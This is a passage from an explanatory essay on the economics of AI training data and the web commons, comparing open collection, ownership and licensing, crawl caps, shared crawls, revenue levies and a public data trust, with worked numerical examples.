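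The AI's ability is also fixed from the start. If it can answer every question that contributors would have answered, they stop contributing altogether, and Gans counts this as a gain because the AI answers more questions than they did. That makes sense for questions that stay the same, but when a new programming language appears, somebody has to write the first answers, and the contributors may have left by then.

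Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that the quality of AI depends on what people produce. In their model, people choose between working unaided, working with AI and not working at all, and over time they switch to whichever option benefits them most. If many choose AI, model collapse is worse in later models. The harm depends on how strong people's reasons are to do a task without AI and on how severe the collapse is. Gans's optimism therefore seems most justified where people enjoy the work or build a reputation by doing it themselves, and where machine-written answers rarely end up in the training data.

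### What closure costs

Blocks on AI crawlers can also stop other crawlers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists journalists, security researchers, archivists and price-comparison services among those who rely on crawling (EFF, 2026). It opposes two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force. One would let publishers use robots.txt to state preferences about AI uses, and those preferences could become legally binding in some countries. The other would have crawlers prove their identity cryptographically, so that a site could admit only approved ones and charge for approval, which small research groups and start-ups might be unable to pay for.

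Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* adds that many blind and partially sighted people use software that reads websites aloud. If site owners start treating any program that fetches a page for a user as a scraper, they may block these tools too.

EFF concedes that AI crawlers slow some sites down or knock them offline, and it supports measures against aggressive bots. The obvious way to keep those measures from blocking archivists is to distinguish archivists from AI developers. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* calls for standards that do this, and several groups are working on them. In *AI Scraping and the Open Web*, Grimmelmann describes new versions of robots.txt that would let sites set conditions on how others use their content. A group of publishers proposed something similar in 2006, but few sites adopted it. Finer controls pose a problem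 for EFF because they would reduce accidental exclusion but make deliberate exclusion, its main worry, easier.

Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, argues for open collection on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that advocates light regulation of data. He writes that models trained only on licensed news and journals would handle informal language, dialects and niche technical subjects badly. He also expects countries that restrict collection to lose AI development to those that do not, and cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which counted 40 notable models from US organisations, 15 from China and 3 from the European Union. Castro says access to data may be one reason among others for this gap. The counts alone cannot show how much of it is due to data access rather than money, chips or the location of the largest technology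 companies.

Castro proposes legal protection for developers that obey opt-outs such as robots.txt, filter out sensitive personal information and describe their training data in general terms. A site could still refuse every crawler, so his proposal would do little to prevent the closure that EFF fears.

### Who is enclosing the commons

Both sides call what they oppose "enclosure", after the conversion of English common land into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. Villagers had held rights to graze animals, gather firewood and grow food on land owned by a local lord. Enclosure surrounded the land with hedges and ditches, gave most of it to wealthy owners and ended many of those rights. Williams therefore thinks that Hardin was wrong about the English commons, and that they ended because landowners took them, not because of overgrazing.

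Boyle's *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003) applied the term "enclosure" to the growth of intellectual property, which brought much that had been common, or of unclear ownership, into private hands. Williams considers this only partly an enclosure, because it did not destroy a way of life. Copyright helped some creators earn a living, and free-software programmers used it to protect shared code through a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms.

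Williams sees the AI companies as the enclosers. Scientists write and review papers largely without direction from markets or managers, and the results build up in a shared literature. Commercial publishers have long tried to control that literature, but they have never controlled the researchers who produce it. Williams thinks AI could end this stalemate, since companies can now turn the whole literature into a private product and may come to generate papers without the researchers. Williams estimates that only low billions of dollars go back to the people who wrote the originals, mostly from Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors, while the companies hope for revenues in the trillions.

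Others say that publishers and technology platforms are the ones enclosing the web. Keller (2026), in *Abundance vs. Scarcity*, warns that paywalls, crawler blocks and per-page crawling charges could make "the enclosure of the digital commons" seem normal and leave smaller publishers and researchers worse off. Authors Alliance, in *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026), makes a similar complaint about platforms that sue scrapers under copyright law, and welcomes a New York judge's December 2025 dismissal of one such theory in a case against OpenAI.

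The English precedent fits neither accusation well. Villagers lost the use of the land, whereas anyone who could read a journal article before a model trained on it can still read it. Williams fears losing the community that writes the articles, which is the depletion argument about incentives again. A new paywall shuts readers out, but the publisher already owned the page and had let people in by choice. The closest match is a case reported in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, where companies holding digitised books claim exclusive rights to use them for AI training although the books are in the public domain.

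Keller also blames AI companies for straining the web, and would rather tax them to support the people who produce information. Until that happens, he regards charges by museums and archives as reluctant self-defence. His organisation, Open Future, has suggested charging AI firms for bulk access to heritage collections, even where the works are in the public domain.

### Too many owners

Closure could also waste text by giving too many people a veto over its use. Heller developed this idea in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) to explain why shops in Moscow stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several parties could each block the use of a shop, so nobody used it. This is the reverse of the problem in an open-access fishery, where too many people may use the resource.

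Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model this mathematically with a car park that drivers can enter only with a permit from each of several owners. Their formulas also apply to a collection of text. Suppose 120 developers and research groups want the collection, and its value to them is spread evenly from almost nothing to $120,000. Each of them needs permission from every owner, and each owner sets its own price.

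| Owners | Price each charges | Total price | Users | Owners' combined income | Total value to users, before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free) | $0 | $0 | 120 | $0 | $7.2 million |
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 60 | $3.6 million | $5.4 million |
| 2 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 40 | $3.2 million | $4.0 million |
| 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 | 20 | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |
| 11 | $10,000 | $110,000 | 10 | $1.1 million | $1.15 million |

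Eleven owners together earn less than a third of what one owner would, because each keeps all the extra revenue from raising its own price, while the lost sales reduce every owner's income. Two owners could together match the single owner's income by charging $30,000 each. If one of them raised its price to $40,000, it would lose only 10 of its 60 buyers and earn $2.0 million instead of $1.8 million, while the other's income would fall to $1.5 million.

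In the car park, the price that earns a single owner the most is also the efficient one, because extra cars cause congestion. Text doesn't get congested, so even a single owner's price is inefficient, because it turns away 60 users who would have gained from a copy without making anyone worse off. Ownership is therefore harder to justify for existing text than for fish. The depletion side can reply that in the first row of the table, where the most people use the text, its writers earn nothing.

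The example also assumes that each user needs every owner's permission, which is seldom true of the web. A developer can usually drop a site that refuses and train on the rest. The anticommons is a greater danger where several people hold rights over the same material, such as a forum thread with dozens of authors. Owners can agree on a joint price, although Heller warns that gathering scattered rights can be "brutal and slow". Buchanan and Yoon add that compensation may not persuade an owner who objects on principle, as some writers do to AI training.

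## The view that training data should be owned and sold

People who think developers should buy their training data accept that any number of developers can use the same text, but they are concerned about future writing. They argue that if authors could refuse developers or charge them, the fees would give people a reason to keep writing. Dai and colleagues name two legal scholars, David Opderbeck and Jonathan Barnett, as defenders of strong rights of this kind, and trace the reasoning to the economist Ronald Coase.

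### Bargaining over a text

Coase argued in 1960 that when rights are clear and bargaining costs little, people trade until things reach their most valuable use, and who held the rights at the start affects only who pays. Suppose that training on an essay is worth $50 to a developer and costs its author $20 in lost readers. If the author holds the right to decide, the developer buys permission for between $20 and $50. If developers may train on anything, this one trains without paying. If the author would instead lose $80, the training does not happen under either rule. An author who holds the right would refuse the $50 or less that the developer would offer, and an author who does not could pay the developer $60 to leave the essay alone.

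Catch quotas are traded for the same reason. Boats with lower costs lease shares from boats with higher costs, regardless of who received the shares first. But a quota rations a limited catch, while an author can sell the same permission to every developer, so the purpose of owning text is to pay for writing. Suppose an investigation costs $500 to write and is worth $100 to each of ten developers. Its total value is $1,000, but no single developer would pay $500 for it. An owner who can charge each of them $60 makes a $100 profit.

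The example also suggests a reason to give the right to the author first. If developers were free to train on anything, an author who wanted to keep an essay out of their models would have to pay every developer not to use it, including firms that don't exist yet.

Barnett (2025), in *The Free Content Illusion*, draws evidence from recent history. When people began sharing music files in the early 2000s, many academics concluded that cheap copying had made strong intellectual property obsolete. Barnett argues that streaming services later restored the income of people who make music, video and books by combining copyright with contracts and technical locks. The news industry mostly failed to do this and struggled. The comparison is a weak test, because newspapers also lost advertising to search engines and social media, which no lock on their articles would have prevented. Streaming services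 also have hundreds of millions of customers, while only a few firms buy text to train large models.

Barnett thinks weak rights help large firms too. Copyhype, a pro-copyright blog, gives the example of Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, which spent tens of millions of dollars scanning books and kept the collection secret. Few newcomers could afford that. A market in licences would help them only if the licences cost much less than the scanning.

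Bargaining over web text would be expensive, because a developer would have to find and pay millions of people. In *Governing the large language model commons*, Makridis and Ammons (2025) propose attaching a non-fungible token to every work that people upload. The token is a unique entry in a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It would name the owner and the terms, and an attached program would grant licences and pass on royalties. Several overlapping bodies would settle disputes, an arrangement that Ostrom called polycentric. Kleros already settles disputes using randomly chosen jurors.

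Makridis and Ammons concede that a token cannot stop anyone copying the file, and that owning the token does not by itself give anyone copyright in the work. They also concede that two people may register nearly identical works, and that authors have little reason to register, and developers little reason to buy through the system, until the other group takes part.

In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick suggest that AI agents could negotiate for authors and developers. They expect some agents to collude or conflict with one another, so they want supervisors over them. They also recall that scholars in the late 1990s predicted digital locks would end the friction in licensing, and that others later hoped blockchains would do the same.

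### What the right would cover

Copyright already gives owners the right to control reproduction, and IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* (2026) reports the US Copyright Office's view that assembling a training collection involves that right. The Office also rejects the claim that all training is fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, and judges are still deciding when the doctrine applies. But copyright protects an author's wording, not the facts in it, so a developer with a lawful copy of an article may owe nothing for a model that restates those facts.

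Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a separate right over training, which they call learnright. They are concerned about artists who can't sell new work because a model produces substitutes for almost nothing, and about news publishers whose articles a model paraphrases. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, renewed the call after a year of protests by writers, actors and artists.

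A third possibility is to give websites a right over AI answers that use their content. This right would follow the loss most closely, because a website loses readers when an AI product answers questions with its content, whether the model learned that content in training or retrieved it moments earlier. It would also be the hardest to price, because someone has to work out how much each source contributed to an answer. The standard method, the data Shapley value, often requires retraining the model on many different subsets of its data. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* describes this method as practical only for sharing money among a few large suppliers. Paying by the volume of material supplied is much easier, but it rewards people who submit large amounts of machine-generated work.

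### Who would hold it

Whether the author, the publisher or the platform holds the right matters a great deal if the aim is to keep people writing, though it would hardly matter if bargaining were as easy as in Coase's argument. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. The users get none of this money, so the deal gives them no new reason to post. If 100 million users shared it equally, each would get 60 cents a year.

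Jurcys and Fenwick are sceptical of publishers' frequent claim to be defending writers. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI in the name of human journalism, once fought its own freelance writers to the Supreme Court over the reuse of their articles in electronic databases. Individual bloggers and photographers cannot threaten to sue as a large publisher can, so Jurcys and Fenwick expect them to rely on whatever deal a larger company makes.

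In the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI*, a discussion sponsored by the Copyright Alliance, Barnett said that licensing should be quite feasible in music because a very small number of companies own most of it. He thinks the same is true of much of the image market, but that literary rights are more scattered. Licensing is therefore cheapest to arrange where creators have already signed their rights away, and those deals are the least likely to pay the people who did the work.

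### What developers buy now

In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) map 78 data deals from 2020 to 2025 and describe a relatively concentrated market. Those deals are a sample, since Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licensing deals at about 280 by April 2026. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort the arrangements into five pricing mechanisms, one of which has no price.

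| Mechanism | Example | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Price per item | HarperCollins books, to Microsoft | $5,000 a title, half to the author |
| Licence to a whole archive or feed | News Corp newspapers, to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| Payment for preparing data | Scale AI, whose workers label and clean data | Varies |
| Commissioning new work | Mercor, which hires experts to write training material | About $450 million a year in revenue |
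| Free public collections | Common Crawl | None |

They also describe an implicit exchange, in which people use a free service and its terms let the company train on whatever they type.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count 24 major deals, of which only 7 pay the people who created the data. The count is rough, because their table marks only about nine deals as paying creators nothing, lists others as unclear or partial, and includes transactions that are hardly sales of content, such as Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica. A clearer pattern is that creators usually get something when books, music and video are sold by the item, but usually get nothing when archives of news and forum posts are sold. The French newspaper Le Monde is an exception, because its journalists won a quarter of the revenue through their union.

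These deals are hard to standardise. A developer has to inspect a dataset to judge what it is worth, but inspecting it also lets the developer copy it. Sellers therefore struggle to prove quality, and most large deals are negotiated privately. Some sellers also take part of their payment in kind, as News Corp did when it received OpenAI credits as well as cash. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that such payments make it harder for a publisher to leave.

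### When there is only one buyer

Suppose one developer is the only customer for a writer's articles. Each article is worth 10 to the developer. The first costs the writer 1 to produce, the second costs 2, and so on, because each additional article takes time from something more valuable than the last one did. The developer sets a price per article, and the writer produces every article that costs no more than that price.

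| Price per article | Articles written | Developer's profit | Writer's income above cost | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The efficient number of articles is 10, since each one up to the tenth is worth at least what it costs to write. The developer does best by offering 5 per article and buying five. A sixth would be worth 10 and cost 6 to write, but the developer would have to pay 6 for the other five as well. Its bill would rise from 25 to 36, so it would be paying 11 for an article worth 10. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony.

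A buyer that pushes down prices would do some good in an open-access fishery, because lower fish prices reduce fishing and let the stock recover. But when the price of writing is low, people produce less of it.

Dai and colleagues model the same problem in AI training as a leader-follower game. The developer moves first and offers each creator a price per unit of effort. Creators then choose how much effort to put in. Effort h costs a creator ch²/2, where c is a constant, so a creator offered a price p chooses h = p/c. The developer combines everyone's work into an AI model and earns more when the model's answers are more precise.

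Each creator tries to give the best answer to some question, and the work can be wrong for two reasons. One is the creator's own error, which effort reduces. The other is a tendency that creators share, such as a fashion or a common prejudice, which some follow closely and original creators hardly follow at all.

In the model, if developers may take all data for free, its price is zero and nobody makes any effort to produce it. This result is partly an assumption, since the model leaves out readers, reputation and the pleasure of writing, all of which kept people publishing before anyone trained AI on their work.

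If creators own their work, they make some effort but too little. To get effort h, the developer has to pay ch per unit, or ch² in total. That is twice what the effort costs the creator, so the developer buys as though effort were twice as expensive as it is. For an original creator, whose work overlaps with nobody else's, every unit of effort adds the same amount to the model's precision, and the developer buys half the efficient amount, as in the example of the ten articles.

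Imitators supply 79 percent of the efficient amount, compared with 50 percent for original creators. Their shortfall is smaller because their work repeats what others have already supplied, so its value falls quickly as more of it arrives. In a large crowd of imitators, the value of extra effort falls with the square of the effort already made, h. Effort is efficient where the cost of extra effort, ch, equals its value, A/h² for some constant A, so h³ = A/c. The developer stops where twice the cost equals the value, which halves h³ and multiplies h by the cube root of a half, or about 0.79.

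Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. Original work falls further short of the efficient amount than imitative work does, though developers don't necessarily pay original writers less than imitators. For example, it might be efficient for an original reporter to work 100 hours and for someone who rewrites other people's stories to work 10, but the developer in the model would get about 50 and 8.

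Their second model follows the market over time and produces the curse of precision, in which imitators rely more on a better model, so their work adds less information to the next one. The developer holds stocks of original and imitative work, and both go out of date, so it must keep buying. It buys in bulk and can't tell the two kinds apart, so it pays the same price for both.

The developer pays every seller to get the work of a few original creators. If nine imitators sell their work for every original creator, the value of the average purchase falls towards a tenth of the value of original work as the imitators' work comes to add almost nothing. The price can't rise above that average, however scarce original work becomes, so original creators with better options leave. The developer can't replace them with more imitation, because the model's precision has a ceiling that falls as imitators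 rely on the model more. Let λ be the strength of that reliance, and choose the constants so that an endless supply of imitative work would give a precision of 1 if no one used AI. The ceiling is then 0.5 when λ is 2.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not have to leave if the developer could pay creators according to their originality. Real prices range from a few cents for a stock image to $5,000 for a book, but they vary by kind of material. The result depends on whether developers can spot originality within a kind. The model also assumes that the developer considers only immediate profit. A firm that expected to need good writers in ten years might pay more to keep them.

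### Selling together

A follower of Coase would object that the losses arise only because the developer sets a price per article and the writer can't negotiate. If the two negotiated a package, they could agree on ten articles for a total of 70, which would raise the developer's profit from 25 to 30 and the writer's from 10 to 15. Large publishers can already negotiate something like this, as in News Corp's five-year deal covering a whole group of newspapers for an overall sum, but a freelance writer has to take the price on offer.

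Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all creators at once. It resembles ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license songs for songwriters and publishers. Those societies mainly spare everyone separate negotiations, but the intermediary would also have to match the developer's bargaining power. Tokens and negotiating agents would therefore not be enough, because they only make bargaining easier.

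The intermediary's contract is a two-part tariff (a price per unit plus a fixed sum). In the example, the unit price is 10, so the writer produces all ten articles. At that price alone, the developer would make no profit and have no reason to take part, so the intermediary also pays it a fixed 30 out of the writer's income. The result is the same as the package deal. The fixed sum doesn't depend on how much anyone writes, so the writer still earns 10 for the tenth article. In the full model, the developer may receive or pay the fixed sum, depending on how much the creators' work overlaps. The intermediary divides the creators' share according to what each adds to the value of the whole, so those whose work is more original get more.

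A developer could offer such a contract itself, but it would set the creators' fixed payment so high that they gained nothing by signing. They would also have to pay up front and trust the developer to buy their work afterwards.

The scheme works in theory because it assumes the intermediary knows everything it needs to, including how original each creator is, how much effort each makes and what the work is worth. Dai and colleagues present it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. They expect pricing to get harder. An intermediary can now use what readers pay for a newspaper as a guide, but it would have no such outside price if AI developers became the main customers for writing. They leave open whether creators would join voluntarily or the law would have to compel them. Joint selling would probably need an exemption from antitrust law.

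In a market with many buyers, an intermediary with enough bargaining power to negotiate with OpenAI could also set prices that shut out universities and start-ups, unless it charged them less. The single owner in the previous section's example set a price that shut out half of the people who wanted the text.

Patently-O's *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution* (2025) recommends a simpler version, a single pool of rights with standard fees. It would answer President Trump's complaint that paying for every article is "not doable", which is true only if developers must negotiate with each owner separately. The US Copyright Office considered collective licensing in 2025 and declined to endorse it without evidence that the market had failed. Dai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a failure but don't measure one. Several large developers also now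 compete for data, and the more of them that bid for the same work, the less any one can hold down the price.

### How payment can cost creators their customers

Even a fair payment can have unwanted effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside its own AI-generated ones, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The model has two creators, one stronger than the other, and customers with different tastes. A customer can buy a creator's picture, which may not be quite what they wanted, or have the AI make one that matches their taste exactly. The AI depends on both creators' work, and a creator who leaves the platform takes her data with her.

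Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. In one, creators must let the platform train on their pictures and earn only a share of their own sales. In the other, creators may refuse, and those who agree also split a share of the AI's revenue. The table uses the constants from one of their examples, scaled to 1,000 customers and dollar prices.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
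| Price of a creator's picture | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI pictures sold | 602 | 925 |
| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they paid | $6,200 | $300 |
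| Total gain | $51,900 | $54,400 |

Both creators let the platform train on their work whether or not it pays for data, and the AI is equally good and costs the same either way. Only the price of the creators' pictures changes. Without payment for data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs. The platform needs her data, so it keeps human pictures cheap enough for some customers to choose hers. Once a share of the AI's revenue covers her costs, the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of human pictures and steers customers towards the AI, so nobody buys her pictures, though she earns more than she did without payment for data.

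In this example, paying creators for their data benefits them, but the platform loses and customers lose nearly all their benefit. The total benefit still rises because more customers get a picture that matches their taste. The platform would pay only if the law required it to, although it may choose to pay when creators' costs are higher. As the AI improves, the platform keeps raising the price of human pictures until the stronger creator, like the weaker one, sells nothing. Without payment for data, improvements in the AI take no further sales from the creators.

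The result weakens if the AI is awkward to use, because some customers go back to human work. Payment by contribution, rather than in equal shares, may be too little to keep a creator whose data adds almost nothing. The most important assumption for the open web is that creators can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues note that a platform with permanent rights to old work would have less reason to protect anyone's sales. A developer that has already copied a website is in that position, and it doesn't set the price of the website's subscriptions. The model therefore fits stock-image libraries much better than crawled pages.

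Luo and colleagues' model also treats the creators' pictures as fixed, so it can't predict whether people would make more or fewer new ones. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* models that choice and finds that a platform can get people to make more valuable work by hand if it pays extra for some of the work they post. Those payments reward the posted work itself, whereas the payments in Luo and colleagues' model come out of the AI's earnings. If AI revenue replaced sales to the public, creators would depend on a single customer, and Dai and colleagues expect the price to be too low in that case.

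## The view that collection should be capped or run in common

If training data is sold, each developer can still collect as much as it can pay for. Some writers would prefer to limit collection, or to have developers collect and pay jointly, as some fishing communities do.

### What a quota could limit

A catch quota works because each tonne landed depletes the stock. Text is non-rival, so limiting how many developers may copy a page would protect nothing and would lose the gains from wide use that Jones and Tonetti describe. A useful limit has to apply to something rival, which here means server capacity or readers' visits.

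A regulator would also struggle to set the cap. Fisheries scientists estimate the stock before they set a catch limit, but nobody knows how many pages a crawler could reach. Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees* (2026) uses a method from ecology, in which researchers mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two random samples of 1,000 pages had 100 pages in common, the web would hold about 10,000. The method assumes that nothing enters or leaves between the samples, but pages appear and vanish every day. A crawler that favors pages it has already visited will also make the web look smaller than it is. Even with a perfect count, a regulator would not know how much crawling could take place without reducing the supply of new pages.

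### A cap on requests to each site

The simplest quota limits how many pages a day crawlers may request from a host, meaning a single web address such as en.wikipedia.org. The site's owner knows how much traffic the server can handle and can set the limit, and the server can refuse requests above it.

*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that Common Crawl's crawler collected 2.2 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts in two weeks, or about four pages a day from the average host. If a hundred developers crawled separately at that rate, the average host would receive fewer than 400 page requests a day, a negligible load for almost any server. Crawlers that return constantly or download large files cause the trouble, mostly for sites with a lot of content. A generous cap could therefore still prevent the worst of it.

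If all crawlers share a cap of 10,000 requests a day, the first to arrive after midnight use them up, so crawlers have a reason to race. If each crawler gets its own 1,000, none gains by hurrying, but an operator that runs ten crawlers under different names gets 10,000. Individual limits therefore only work if the site owner knows who operates each crawler. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* that technology firms sometimes get around rate limits or mask where their requests come from. Even crawlers that identify themselves do not reliably follow a site's instructions. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which obedience to robots.txt depended on the crawler and on the instruction. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons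 asks for agreed ways of identifying bots, with safeguards for privacy and public-interest uses.

A cap would cut server load, and it might keep open some sites whose owners would otherwise close them because of the cost. It would do very little to stop sites losing readers. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask an AI system a question that one page answers, and 400 of them would otherwise have visited the page. The system links to the page, but only 40 people follow the link, so the site loses 360 visits a day. If the system fetches the page for every question, the server handles 1,000 requests a day. Under a cap of ten requests a day, the system would store a copy and reuse it. The server would handle only ten requests, but the site would still lose 360 visits.

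Vincent, who made the quasi-enclosure argument with Pham, lists lost traffic as a separate problem from unpaid use, because a site can sell a licence to its content and still lose more from the drop in visitors than the licence pays.

Refusing AI crawlers altogether would work better if nobody else published the same information. But if the system can answer from a competitor's page, or from what it learned in training, the site that refuses loses 400 visits instead of 360. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found something similar among real publishers. About three-quarters of the top publishers in their data refused AI crawlers in robots.txt at various dates from mid-2023. Zhao and Berman compared how visits changed at each publisher after its refusal with how they changed at those that had not yet refused or never did. Within six weeks,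 publishers that refused had lost about 7 percent of their weekly visits. Some of those visits could have been bots, but household browsing records show a fall of about the same size, though the estimate is less precise. Zhao and Berman think the main cause was that AI answers stopped mentioning the publishers, so fewer people went to their sites directly.

The study's main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google began putting AI summaries above its search results. Publishers that refused may also have differed from the others in ways the comparison misses. The study measures the effects of publishers acting separately, whereas under a cap that covered every site, a competitor could not pick up the mentions that one publisher gave up. Still, the study provides no evidence that limiting copies brings readers back.

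### One crawl for everyone

In some fishing cooperatives the members share the catch, so no boat gains by racing the others. If ten developers shared one crawl rather than running ten, the load on each site would fall to about a tenth, and every developer could still have all the pages. The crawl's operator would set the pace, and site owners would have one crawler to watch instead of ten.

Common Crawl already offers a shared crawl of the web to anyone who wants it. Masanès (2026), in *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control*, describes a campaign for governments to treat web crawling, and the stored and indexed copies it produces, as public infrastructure for Europe. Six organisations agreed the campaign's declaration in Berlin in October 2026, and 18 more had signed by early December. Masanès, whose organisation, Internet Archive Europe, is a signatory, complains that Europe is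 spending tens of billions of euros of public money on AI while neither governing nor funding the web data that AI depends on.

A voluntary shared crawl doesn't stop anyone from running a private one, and developers have reasons to do so. Common Crawl published its November snapshot four days after finishing a two-week crawl, which is too slow for a system that answers questions about today's news. A developer with a better private collection would also give up an advantage by sharing it. Since everyone can use a shared crawl, each developer would rather somebody else paid for it. A government could pay, but it would also have to restrict private crawling to get the full reduction in load on websites.

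Publishers may also object to a shared crawl. Southern (2026), in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, reports that Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping their content and remove protected material from its datasets. For a publisher that objects to training, a free archive can be worse than private crawling, because developers that could never have collected the text themselves can get it from the archive. But a shared crawl does give such a publisher a single place to opt out, and Common Crawl keeps a ledger of sites that have done so.

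A shared crawl could also help with contamination, since its operator could filter out machine-written pages once for everybody. But if the filter removed good writing by mistake, every model would be trained without it. Websites would still lose visits.

### A levy on AI services

Open Future, where Keller works, would let developers copy open pages freely and charge AI companies based on what they earn. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. In Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons*, Keller favours charging a company when it sells an AI service rather than when it trains a model, because nobody knows during training what the model will earn, and tracing its value to particular works is technically difficult. Researchers and makers of open models would also face no charge until somebody sells something.

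Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026) proposes that any company selling access in the European Union to a model trained on publicly available content should pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. In exchange, rights holders would lose their current right under EU copyright law to opt out of commercial training on openly available work. They could still put work behind a paywall and license it, and the proposal does not cover grounding. Most of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters would also get a fixed share.

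Lawmakers would set the rate of a levy on AI companies. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) discusses a suggestion by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, for an interim fee of 5 to 7 percent of AI companies' global revenue. Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year in Europe and their answers reduce European publishers' income by €1 billion. At Voss's rates, a levy on the European revenue would raise €500 million to €700 million. If 60 percent went to creators and rights holders, publishers would share €300 million to €420 million with novelists and photographers who had no web traffic to lose.

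Checking levy payments would mean reading company accounts instead of server logs. Open Future argues that a levy reduces the need for itemised records of training data, because it can rest on the assumption that every model it covers used protected work. Revenue is harder to establish, because a company that builds its model into a search engine may never sell access to the model. The paper does not settle what unit of use to count where access has to be assumed.

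A tax on landed fish works by making extra boats unprofitable. A levy on a developer's revenue would not reduce server load in the same way, because the developer owes the same amount whether it fetches a page once or a thousand times. The levy is meant to replace the income that AI answers take away, and it is the only one of these designs so far that addresses lost visits. Whether it would also lead people to write more depends on how the fund pays out. If it pays for everything ever published, an author gets money for old books whether or not she writes another. Payment by volume would again reward machine-written text. Grants to institutions avoid both problems, but someone has to choose the institutions.

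The proposal could also lead some owners to restrict access to their texts. Without an opt-out, an owner who wants to keep a text out of training would have to put it behind a login or paywall. To limit this, the levy would have to be high enough that most owners would rather take the money.

Some AI companies support the idea. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, called for a revenue levy paid into a central European fund and said it would protect developers from lawsuits over training (ITPro, *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*). In the same month, the European Parliament voted for voluntary collective licences and rejected a flat payment in return for permission to train on everything. The vote went against a study done for the Parliament, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), which used an economic model to support a compulsory licence at a rate set by a regulator.

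Rights holders have fought similar plans in Australia. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported in July that AI companies were proposing a fund for creative workers. By October the government was reportedly considering legal protection for developers that paid into a pool or signed a set number of licensing deals. A joint letter to the prime minister, published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, said this would let developers take work without permission and destroy a growing market in voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) objected to "licensing quotas" among the options. Such a quota would set a minimum number of purchases but no limit on what a developer takes, so it is close to the opposite of a catch quota.

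Open Future replies that licensing can't reach most of the content that models learn from, because the deals are between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. A licence also doesn't guarantee that authors get paid, as researchers argue in work described by Rijo (2026) in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues propose a trust that would combine the shared crawl with the levy and add control over who may train models. A national body run by trustees would scrape the web and license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Some of the money would go to people who contribute to the commons, much as Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs goes to its artists. The trustees could also attach conditions, such as audits of a model's output or limits on bulk text generation.

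The trust could therefore help with all four routes to depletion. One scrape would replace many, royalties would restore some of the reasons to publish, and the conditions would address contamination. Users of sites that prohibit scraping could choose to join, which might give them a better way to bargain than closing off access. But this depends on developers using only the trust's data. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists scrape too, so they suggest three checks on developers that have agreed to the terms.

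The trust could hide secret questions and answers in its data. Only a model trained on the data would give the secret answers. This test would show that a developer used the trust's data, but a developer could add a private collection and still pass the test.

To let the trust catch that, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used between them. The trust would repeat the training for some of these intervals and check whether it got nearly the same model. It would also check that the first copy was random, since a model already trained on a private collection would not be. Repeating every interval would take as much computation as the original training, and Chan and colleagues found no sampling method with a formal guarantee against cheating.

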